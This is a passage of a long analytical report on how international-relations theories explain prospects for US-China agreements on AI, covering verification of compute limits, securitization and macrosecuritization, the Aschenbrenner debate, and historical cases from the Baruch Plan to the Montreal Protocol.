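| Regulate AI weapons | Rules for armed drones | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

Nobody can yet verify the agreements that would therefore restrict dangerous AI most directly. The main obstacle is that inspections can expose secrets, as Vaynman and Volpe pointed out. Harack and colleagues propose a way around this problem.

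Suppose China wants to show that a data centre has trained no forbidden model. Equipment that both countries have inspected produces a cryptographic commitment for each computation, a short string that reveals nothing about the data but lets anyone confirm later that a file is the original. China takes the files to a neutral data centre that the two countries built and guard together. The machines there confirm that the files match the commitments and run American tests on the files. The United States learns whether the computations passed without seeing the files. The tests stay hidden from China so that it cannot train a model merely to pass them.

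Some chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. Engineers could also add new equipment to the data centre's network, which Harack and colleagues think might be built and installed after several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take years and would be harder for a rival to trust. These methods cover only the data centres that a state declares, so the other side would still need satellites, electricity records and spies to look for hidden ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 mechanisms and arranges them in six layers, because a scheme is only as strong as its weakest part.

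Parts of this already work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which each could inspect the code and run it on the others' private data without seeing that data. He thinks existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. People who work on the problem estimate that a system fit to protect state secrets would take a few more years, assuming governments start in earnest.

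Inspectors also need something definite to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on computing power as a stand-in for danger because the science of AI safety can't yet support a ban on unsafe systems. It also suggests that the United States might not need international cooperation if export controls and strong cybersecurity preserved its lead. Keeping that lead could protect Americans from a rival's AI, but it wouldn't prevent them from losing control of their own systems.

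### Research that rivals could share

A government may fear that joint safety research will strengthen its rival. Bucknall and colleagues identify four such worries: the work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance at sabotage. The first has a precedent, because training models on human feedback, a standard safety technique, also made them more useful.

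Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research one of the safer areas for rivals to cooperate on, because a method for proving how much computing power a training run used doesn't help anyone build a better model. Partners would still have to guard against a hidden flaw that let one of them fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are also fairly safe, since they mostly record what everyone already knows.

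Rivals find it harder to cooperate on joint infrastructure and testing. Computers bought for safety research can also train dangerous systems. Testers looking for a model's full abilities also discover ways to improve it. For example, they found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it better at many tasks. A joint test of whether AI could help attack a power grid might require each country to explain its grid to the other. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk.

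These judgements are about categories, and the details of a project could reverse them. But rivals have cooperated in this way before. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear explosions with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans. Later the two countries jointly tested methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests. In AI safety research, American scientists have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country since 2017, although most American work has no foreign co-author.

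### Do institutions only reflect power?

In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer argued that institutions have no important influence of their own, because powerful states create them to serve their interests and disregard them when those interests change. He added that liberals worry about cheating but neglect relative gains. In his view, even perfect inspection wouldn't persuade a state to accept a deal that strengthened its rival more than itself.

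Keohane had claimed a decade earlier that institutions "not only reflect, but also affect" world politics. He accepted that American power had helped create the economic institutions that followed the Second World War. But he argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, and that these institutions had partly survived the decline of American dominance. Even governments that wanted protection from imports often pressed exporters to limit sales "voluntarily" rather than openly break trade rules. In 1995 Keohane and Lisa Martin answered Mearsheimer by asking why governments would spend so much effort on institutions that made no difference. They also argued that institutions can ease fears about relative gains by showing how much each side is getting.

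Keohane's own historical account also gives Mearsheimer some support. For some years the United States followed international monetary rules that restricted it, but it broke them in 1971. Most of Keohane's evidence concerns trade and money, where a partner's cheating rarely threatens a state's survival. That evidence is a fairly good guide to AI if AI offers a series of smaller advantages, but a poor one if it offers a decisive military advantage.

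### What liberals should expect from AI talks

Liberals, like realists, expect the United States and China to begin with modest steps such as incident reporting and shared definitions. Realists expect these steps to remain minor unless the balance of power favours more, but liberals expect them to make later agreements easier if they are used regularly, because regular use would give each government information about the other and give officials on both sides a stake in continuing.

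Liberal theory also predicts that better verification will make more ambitious limits possible, including some that benefit one side more than the other. Rivals should find it easier to agree on limits if inspectors can detect cheating well before it produces a decisive lead, and if the companies that would bear the costs can't block ratification. Where experts in both countries come to agree about the danger, officials should start to describe restraint as being in their own national interest.

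If Washington and Beijing had a verification system they both trusted and still refused any limit on AI, that would count against the liberal explanation that rivals fail to cooperate because they lack information. The two governments would be refusing because of what they want, or because of what each fears the other would gain, and more inspectors would not help.

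## How do constructivists explain which threat a state sees?

Constructivists study how shared ideas shape international politics, and they try to explain why states want and fear what they do. They argue that a government works out its interests from its view of what sort of country it leads and who its friends and enemies are, and that it forms this view partly through its dealings with other states.

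### Friends, rivals and enemies

The constructivist Alexander Wendt observed in the 1990s that 500 British nuclear weapons worried the United States less than 5 North Korean ones. Britain could do far more damage, but Americans regard it as a friend.

In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), Wendt accepted that no authority stands above states but denied that this alone forces them into self-help. He imagined two parties meeting for the first time. One makes a gesture, the other guesses what it means and responds, and after enough rounds they come to expect either threats or restraint from each other. If they expect threats, they arm, and each sees the other's weapons as confirmation. On this account, self-help is a habit that states have taught one another. It is hard to break because one aggressive state can force the others to keep it up.

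Wendt later listed conditions that could lead states to identify with each other. One was a common fate, in which each state's survival depends on what happens to the whole group. Loss of control over AI would fit that description. He didn't think a common fate was enough, since states must also trust each other to show restraint. This resembles the trust game, but the race models keep the players' preferences fixed, while Wendt thought repeated restraint could change them. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race, it could lower the teams' enmity, so that a rival's success no longer looked like a disaster.

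### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how governments come to treat something as a threat in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply this account to the United States in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Suppose a president tells Congress that a rival is about to build superintelligence, that the nation will not survive if it succeeds, and that the army must take over the country's AI companies. The president is the speaker and the nation is the referent object. The rival's project is the claimed threat, the takeover is the exceptional measure, and Congress is the audience. The speech alone is what these scholars call a securitizing move. Securitization happens when the audience accepts that the danger justifies breaking the normal rules. The audience differs by country,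 and a leader who faces no elected legislature may need to convince only the ruling party and the army.

Constructivist theory explains how people come to accept a threat, whether or not the threat is real. In 2001, road accidents killed about 42,000 Americans and the attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000. The attacks led to a war, a new government department and much wider surveillance, while road safety was still funded through ordinary budgets. Some of that difference was reasonable, since terrorists can plan another attack, but the number of deaths didn't determine which problem was treated as a security threat.

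Officials can also treat AI as a security matter without naming an enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish the language of threat, which points to an adversary and calls for emergency action, from the language of risk, which describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions. They coded 25 American texts from government, technical organizations and the press. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20 percent of the codes they assigned concerned regulation and less than 2 percent concerned militarization. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 3 percent concerned regulation and 11 percent concerned militarization. The commission's report referred to China 696 times.

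Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes mostly from each body's mandate. The finding is fairly modest, because a commission on national security was always likely to write about adversaries. Still, officials who served the same country and faced the same rival described AI quite differently.

Not every safety measure needs an emergency to justify it. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and tests, and regulators ask for similar reports from drug companies and aircraft makers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a government would probably need to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above some level of ability. Wæver warned that states may use such emergencies to expand their own power.

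### When humanity is the thing to protect

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver extended securitization theory to macrosecuritization, in which the referent object, the thing to be protected, is larger than a state. During the Cold War each bloc claimed to defend a way of life, and governments treated local disputes as part of that struggle. The referent object can also be humanity, but Buzan and Wæver thought nations and civilizations hold people's loyalty better, partly because their members can define themselves against outsiders.

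In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that is a clear attempt at macrosecuritization. It named extinction as the danger and compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat language. They class the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety as risk language because the scientists there, though they also warned of a catastrophe for humanity, asked mainly for research and regulation.

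But scientists can only make the move, and an audience has to accept it. There is no world government to do this, so the audience that matters is the few governments able to build or stop the most powerful AI systems.

### Sears's two accounts of danger

In 2020, Nathan Sears proposed making humankind the referent object of security policy, meaning the thing it protects. His doctoral dissertation later asked why states so rarely do this. He called the usual outcome macrosecuritization failure, in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents a danger as a threat to humanity's survival and proposes extraordinary action, but states do too little to remove it.

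Sears argued that two accounts of the danger compete inside each great power. They differ in what they would protect, what they fear and what they recommend:

| | Protecting humanity | Protecting the nation |
|---|---|---|
| What must survive | Humankind | The state and its people |
| What threatens it | The technology or the war it makes possible | A rival that gets ahead |
| What to do | Mutual restraint and limits on sovereignty | Military strength, deterrence and a lead over the rival |

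If the first account prevails in the great powers, they may agree to act together. If the second prevails, they fear their rivals more than the common danger. Sears thought the result depended on three conditions. One is whether the distribution of power among states is stable, since a government that expects to be overtaken has more reason to watch its rival. Another is how much influence the people promoting each account have at home, and what they stand to gain. The last is what political leaders believe about the threats.

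Besides AI, his main cases were the 1940s attempt to put atomic energy under international control and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He looked more briefly at others, including the hole in the ozone layer, where states did act.

Sears began his account of AI in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race. Sears concluded that the great powers had nevertheless come to treat AI mainly as a means to national supremacy. The public record largely fits his view. In 2017 China's government set out to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2019 President Trump issued an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI, which included a plan to protect the country's technological advantage.

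All three of Sears's conditions were unfavourable. China was catching up with the United States, defence officials had easier access to leaders than scientists who worried about superintelligence, and few leaders had shown any sign of believing those scientists. But Sears defended his dissertation in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023), a month before the release of ChatGPT and a year before the first international summit on AI safety, so the case covers neither. Any change in leaders' beliefs since then would be a new test of his theory.

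Critics have also questioned the idea of macrosecuritization failure because its definition includes an inadequate response, so such failures leave humanity in danger by definition. Finding out whether national language causes them requires studying the cases. A government might also remove a danger for purely national reasons, in which case humanity would be safer even though the appeal to humanity had failed.

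Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give examples of how that could happen with AI. A state that feared terrorists might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would also protect people in other countries. The United States might make AI companies guard their model weights, the files that contain a trained system, to stop China from copying them, which would also keep them from criminals. Officials in both cases would be thinking only of their own country. National language does harm when it leads states to militarize AI, cut safety in order to win, or consider striking a rival's data centres. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect depends less on whose survival is at stake than on which threat officials name and what they do about it. This conclusion significantly amends the argument of Sears, who tied concern for the nation to fear of a rival.

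### The same words for different dangers

Even if every government accepted that AI was dangerous, they might have different dangers in mind. The preprint *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts that the European Union, the United States and China issued between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

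They mapped which terms appear near each other. A window 15 words wide moves along the text, and the software links terms that share a window more often than chance would explain. It scores each pair with a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

score = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

where p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term and p(x,y) is the share that contains both. The score is 0 if the terms are unrelated and 1 if they always appear together. If two terms each appear in 10 percent of windows, chance would put both in 1 percent. If they actually share 4 percent, the score is 0.43.

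Guo and Zhang also measured how many other terms each term is linked to and how well connected those other terms are. They take the second measure as a sign of where officials exercise control.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High-risk | Risk | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| Term best linked to other well-connected terms | Conformity assessment | Education | Generated content |
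| Closest terms to "safety" or *anquan* | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |
| Guo and Zhang's reading | A product to certify | A system to make reliable | A service that must not disturb social order |

They conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name, a condition they call structural incommensurability, and that better coordination alone can't overcome it.

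The evidence is much stronger for some links than for others. In the EU texts, "health" falls in 975 windows and shares 715 of them with "safety", so that link is well supported. The Chinese link between "stability" and *anquan* has less evidence, with 128 shared windows out of 135. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each fall in only 15 windows, which is what a single use of a word would produce when the window is 15 words wide. The finding that American officials think of safety as sound engineering therefore seems to rest on one passage. A law, an executive order and a diplomatic initiative would also use different vocabulary even if one government had written all three.

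Guo and Zhang go too far when they say their results undermine the realist idea of competition over a single asset. Two countries can regulate chatbots differently and still compete for the same military advantage. They can also agree not to build a system nobody can control without first agreeing on what makes a product safe. Guo and Zhang's warning is more useful for practical arrangements, such as a promise by the United States and China to report "AI safety incidents". American officials might expect reports of malfunctions, while Chinese officials might also expect reports of chatbots spreading forbidden political content.

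### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

The standard example of national securitization of AI is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He argued that AGI could arrive by 2027 and superintelligence would soon follow. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that China was still in the race. He thought a Chinese victory might produce a totalitarian world order that nobody could ever overthrow.

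Axios (2024) quoted Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligence would become the United States' most important national defence project. He also thought American companies were about to leak their most important discoveries to China. According to the summary on his website, For Our Posterity, he expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because he thought no startup could handle superintelligence.

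He argued for speed partly on grounds of safety. A lead of one or two years would let the United States spend an extra six months making sure that superintelligence did what people wanted, while a lead of one or two months would not. He accepted that loss of control was a danger but thought researchers could probably solve the problem if they had the time.

Critics who draw on Sears say that Aschenbrenner helps create the race he describes. One of them counted 31 uses of "national security" in his essay and six of "humanity". The New Atlantis wrote in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* that he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project. If American officials believe him and start one, Chinese officials will see it and respond, and his prediction will look correct.

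The critics' best argument is that a government would hardly spend so much on AGI if it saw it as an ordinary technology, so somebody must first persuade it that the nation's survival is at stake. Aschenbrenner expected the computing power for AGI to cost about a trillion dollars a year and use at least a fifth of the electricity the United States now produces. Without that persuasion, AGI might arrive later, and states would give up less by pausing because they wouldn't yet have decided to buy something so expensive. Private investors could pay instead, which weakens the argument. The critics also doubt that a government that had built up a lead out of fear would then use it to slow down. The original Manhattan Project, for example, carried on after Germany's bomb programme had failed.

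Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. This is a reason to examine his assumptions closely, but it doesn't show that they are false. Werner made a similar point about AI companies whose warnings about China also helped them avoid regulation.

Aschenbrenner's defenders reply that generals and ministers can see the military uses of AI for themselves. They argue that if superintelligence would decide who rules the world, states will compete for it whatever an essayist writes, and it is better that democracies prepare. Some readers agree that he dismissed a pause without arguing properly against it, but add that his critics haven't shown that one is achievable either. Part of the disagreement is about a technical question, how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. People have good reason to value a lead if they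 think a few extra months would be enough, but not if they think it might take decades.

Events since 2024 have so far given little support to the charge that Aschenbrenner's essay was a self-fulfilling prophecy. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. But Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by May 2026 most of Aschenbrenner's political proposals had stalled or been reversed. Congress hadn't voted trillions of dollars, the leading companies hadn't merged their efforts, and the government had loosened export controls. Dubach calls this verdict provisional, since some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. The essay may still have made it more respectable to describe AI development as a race, and rivals can respond to language as well as to budgets. To show that this happened, we would need evidence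 that Chinese officials changed their plans because of such American statements.

### Who would speak for humanity?

In *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, Hobson and Corry (2023) criticize the alternative to national securitization that Sears proposed in 2020. They point out that "humanity" has no government or spokesman, so whoever claims to protect it also gets to decide what it needs. Powerful states have often used the word to justify conquest, and have at times excluded some peoples from its meaning. Treating humanity as a single victim also hides that some countries create far more of the danger than others.

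Hobson and Corry also worry about using the language of emergency for distant risks. An army can defeat a threat, but a risk is a possibility that never quite disappears, so measures against it may never end. They cite Bostrom's discussion of a world in which only pervasive surveillance could stop someone from using a devastating technology. At worst, they think, existential security would become the work of a global security elite and extend the existing hierarchy among states.

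Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already shifting power and locking in policies. The ceiling on training runs from the report's opening example shows how this might happen. The United States and China could set the limit just above their own largest systems, inspect everyone else, and describe the arrangement as protecting humankind. A government in Brazil or India could believe every warning about loss of control and still have reason to object to who sets the limit and who benefits. The two powers could address that objection by giving other states a say and access to the benefits. The objection doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, and loss of control would harm countries shut out of the decision as much as those that made it.

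Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, has the opposite worry, that states will never put humanity first. Writing about nuclear weapons, he supports existential security but argues that it can succeed only if states come to see it as their own national interest. They already have a self-interested reason to do so, since a nuclear winter would destroy them too. He attributes their failure to act on that reason to ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. A country that has long thought of itself as a nuclear power may keep its weapons even when they endanger it, because giving them up would mean becoming a different sort of country.

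Something similar could happen with AI if Americans came to see technological leadership, or Chinese leaders came to see national rejuvenation, as part of their country's identity. An agreement might then fail even though it would make both countries safer. Lewis-Jones wants rivals to seek security with each other instead of against each other. For that to work, each government would need a way to accept limits without seeming to its own people to have given up the country's place in the world.

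### Is the frame a cause or a symptom?

Realists can reply that states that are rivals for other reasons will talk like rivals, and that their language may have no effect of its own. Sears's theory allows for this, because one of his three conditions is the distribution of power. If that condition alone decided which account of the threat prevailed, officials' words would only pass on the effects of changes in the balance of power.

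Even within one government, Biden's White House and the security commission described AI very differently, so rivalry doesn't fully determine language. A government's actions can also differ from its language. In October 2023, the month Biden issued his order describing AI in terms of risk and regulation, his administration tightened its controls on the sale of AI chips to China.

To show that a frame matters, researchers need cases in which the language changes while the balance of power stays about the same. A new leader might take office, or an accident might frighten ministers, without either country advancing relative to the other in AI. If the government then accepted a limit it had previously rejected, and its internal records showed officials citing the danger to everyone as a reason, that would be good evidence for the constructivists. It would count against them if governments began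 to speak of shared danger only after they had fallen behind or had already decided to negotiate. Experiments can hold rivalry fixed and vary only the wording, though the participants are rarely people who negotiate for governments.

The order of events also matters, because leaders' language may have helped to start the race if they named the other country as the threat before it had powerful AI. If they did so only afterward, they may have been describing what they saw.

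## Did appeals to common survival change earlier negotiations?

Diplomats have negotiated over dangers to all humanity since the 1940s, and some of those talks produced real limits. An appeal to common survival deserves credit if it led a government to accept a limit it would otherwise have refused. It could do that by making officials care more about foreigners, or by convincing them that their own country was in danger. The second effect is easy to miss because the result looks like ordinary self-interest.

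### Atomic energy, 1942 to 1946

The United States began building an atomic bomb in earnest in 1942 because it feared that Germany would get one first. By 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr was urging Roosevelt and Churchill to discuss international control with the Soviet Union before an arms race started. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the project's science for the government, gave similar advice that September out of concern for American security. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years. They thought that after that, only agreements against secret research and surprise attack could protect the country from much bigger bombs.

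In March 1946 a government committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, mostly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. It argued that inspectors would have to guess what a government intended, because the same plants can make fuel for power stations and material for bombs. The report therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any such plant under national control would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. If a state seized one of the authority's plants, the seizure would warn other states, which would also have plants on their own soil.

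The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He kept the international authority and its right of access to every country, and insisted on swift punishment for violators. His plan barred the five great powers from using their Security Council vetoes to protect a violator, because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working, because, he said, a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

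Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. As Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington, Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Arrangements for control would come later.

Each proposal suited the country that made it. The American plan would have let surveyors map Soviet uranium and inspectors travel through Soviet territory while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs with no reliable way to detect the secret project that Stalin had already made a priority. Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) stresses that the plan's international authority would have decided by majority vote and that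 the United States had the majority. The UN commission endorsed the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

The fight over the veto may have mattered less than it seemed. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded Baruch's speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Seriously punishing a great power would have meant war, whether or not there was a vote. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* describes treaty terms under which a grave violation could also give other states a right of self-defence, which needs no permission from the Security Council. The clause therefore made the plan harder for Moscow to accept and added little to American security.

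A plan without it would probably have failed too. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. They also had reason to distrust an appeal in humanity's name. Vuori observes in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* that such appeals can hide whose interests they serve, and Baruch, who claimed to represent the peoples of the world, was also speaking for the only country with the bomb.

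*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears's work, traces the failure partly to disagreement about the danger. Many scientists thought that the bomb required international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. Their doubts had some basis, since in mid-1946 the United States had about ten bombs and no country yet had an arsenal that could threaten humanity. By the time most people recognized the danger, the superpowers had built their armed forces and alliances around nuclear weapons, which made the weapons hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about the harm it will do.

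The article also explains why the arrangement has lasted. Many people believe that nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer, though it would make the next one far worse. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1 percent a year, a president would face a risk of about 4 percent in a four-year term, but a war would become more likely than not within 69 years. Each generation of leaders enjoys most of the benefit and passes most of the risk to later generations and other countries.

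Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) give a broader explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They argue that the system of sovereign states assumes humanity will last forever. Anyone who warns that it might not is therefore challenging the system, and policymakers respond by treating the threat as something people can live with indefinitely. Baruch's authority would have greatly limited states' sovereignty. But the theory accounts only for failures, and it would be more convincing if it also explained why states accepted limits to save the ozone layer.

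The appeal did put international control on the agenda in 1946, but it didn't settle who would give up an advantage first. Hatz reports Zaidi and Dafoe's view that the shock of the bomb made governments consider, for a few years, proposals that would normally have seemed naive.

### Biological weapons, 1968 to 1972

In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which states were less willing to give up. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. He warned that they could cause global epidemics and said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction".

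The United States gave up biological weapons mainly out of national interest. The weapons work slowly, depend on the weather and might infect the side that uses them, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson also argued to officials that a country with an expensive nuclear arsenal had nothing to gain by showing poorer countries how to kill on a similar scale for much less money.

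In the same announcement, Nixon promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first but kept them for retaliation, because American commanders thought they might need them. This is good evidence that military value mattered more than revulsion. If revulsion or concern for humanity had decided the matter, he would probably have given up chemical weapons too.

The Soviet Union insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together until 1971, when it accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons. States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. In the preamble, they declare that they are acting "for the sake of all mankind". The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Baruch had refused that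 arrangement for atomic bombs, but the United States could accept it for biological weapons because it had already abandoned them.

The Soviet government then expanded its programme in secret. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and it was 1992 before President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

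The United States and the Soviet Union signed the same appeal to mankind, so the appeal can't explain why the United States gave up its weapons and the Soviet Union built more. It may still have helped to make the weapons shameful. Soviet leaders hid their programme, and hardly any government has openly claimed a right to such weapons since. That has some value, but the treaty had no inspectors and so could not deal with secret programmes.

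### Nuclear winter, Reagan and Gorbachev

In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations of how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. In their central case, a 5,000-megaton war cooled the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25°C for weeks. A war of only 100 megatons, all aimed at cities, had nearly as severe an effect. Soviet scientists ran their own model and also found drastic cooling. If the scientists were right, nuclear winter threatened the attacker's own country as well as the rest of the world.

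Reagan and Gorbachev both said they had taken notice of the warnings about nuclear winter. In a newspaper interview in February 1985, Reagan brought up the year without a summer that followed a volcanic eruption in the 1810s and asked what a full nuclear exchange would do. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the Soviet and American models had been a great stimulus to act. At their Geneva meeting in November 1985, the two declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

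However, Reagan had been saying much the same since 1982, before Sagan and his colleagues published. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years and had announced his missile defence plan in March 1983. Officials also used the research on nuclear winter to argue for policies other than disarmament. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that it strengthened the case for existing policies, including missile defence. Gorbachev's remark is stronger evidence, though he made it many years later and was describing his own motives. He also faced an economy that could barely support the arms race, and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 had shown him the effects of a release of radiation much smaller than a nuclear war would cause.

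The timing doesn't fit well either. By the summer of 1986, two American climate scientists had used a better model and found much milder cooling. Later models have again produced severe cooling, and researchers still argue about how much smoke would rise. The leaders' boldest discussion, about abolishing nuclear weapons, took place that October in Reykjavik. It collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on missile defence to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

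The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in December 1987 that eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. National interests explain its terms better than fear of nuclear winter does. The treaty removed American missiles that could hit Soviet territory within minutes and Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe and Asia, and it let inspectors into both countries. But it covered only a few percent of the two countries' warheads. The remaining arsenals far exceeded the 100 megatons that, by the 1983 estimates, could cause a nuclear winter, so by those estimates the treaty made the world hardly any safer from one.

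Gorbachev changed the Soviet Union's rhetoric, and its conduct then changed too, as constructivists would expect. But the Soviet economy was falling behind at the same time, and realists would use that to explain the change. The prospect of nuclear winter probably deepened the fear of war that Reagan and Gorbachev already felt, and it may have made Gorbachev more willing to take risks for an agreement.

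### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Western European governments mostly declined to follow, and Britain, whose largest chemical company exported CFCs, led the resistance.

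An appeal to common catastrophe failed at first in the ozone negotiations. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) recounts that in 1985 American negotiators warned of a sudden collapse of the ozone layer, and Europeans accused them of scaremongering. Then scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and a large international assessment linked further growth in CFCs to heavy ozone losses. DuPont, the biggest CFC producer, had dismissed the theory that CFCs deplete ozone as speculative in the 1970s. In 1986, as research on substitutes made progress, it supported an international limit.

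Reagan's officials were still divided over strict controls, which the budget office opposed and the Environmental Protection Agency favoured. According to a senior participant, a study by the president's economic advisers was a major breakthrough because it found that preventing future skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. In September 1987 the negotiators in Montreal agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, a compromise between America's proposed 95 percent cut and Europe's proposed freeze. The US Senate approved the protocol unanimously.

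Sunstein sets the American estimates for Montreal beside those for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gases of industrialized countries:

| | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Cost to the United States | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Benefit if the United States acted alone | $1,373 billion | About zero |

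The agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol's benefit to the United States was about 170 times its cost. Even if the agency had overstated the benefit a hundredfold, it would still have exceeded the cost. The United States would also have gained by making the same cuts alone, so Sunstein argues that it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The benefit figure shouldn't be taken literally. It assumes that without controls, more than five million Americans would die of skin cancer by 2165. Sunstein's rough estimate for the whole world, adapted from a Canadian study that stops in 2060, is only 333,500 avoided deaths and a net gain of about $900 billion. If both estimates used the same method, the world couldn't gain less than the United States alone, so at least one figure reflects its assumptions more than the effects of protecting the ozone layer. But the American figure was the one officials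 had. It also shows that a national calculation need not be short-sighted, since most of the Americans it counted had not been born.

By acting alone, the United States would only have delayed the loss of ozone. The agency expected 50 percent of the ozone to disappear by 2100 without controls, 49 percent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 percent under the protocol. Americans needed other countries to join, and some of those had less to gain. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that the protocol changed those countries' choice by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, which made staying out more costly as more countries joined.

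Suppose that joining a treaty costs a country 5 and brings it 3 in extra protection. If it stays out, it can't trade with members and loses 0.1 for each one. With ten members, staying out saves the country a net 2 and loses it 1 in trade, so it stays out. With 30 members, it would lose 3 in trade, so it joins. Once membership passes 20, every such country wants to join. Barrett points out that joining such a treaty then resembles a trust game.

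Poor countries got ten extra years and money to help them switch. Barrett adds that these payments didn't remove the cooperation problem, because the rich countries now had to make sure they each paid. The trade rules seem to have kept working. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022) found in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* that countries that opened up to trade ratified later amendments faster. Every country had joined by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

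Evidence of a shared danger did change what governments wanted, but mostly by showing them what would happen to their own citizens. The substitutes then made it cheap to act, and the trade rules made it expensive to stay out.

### Climate

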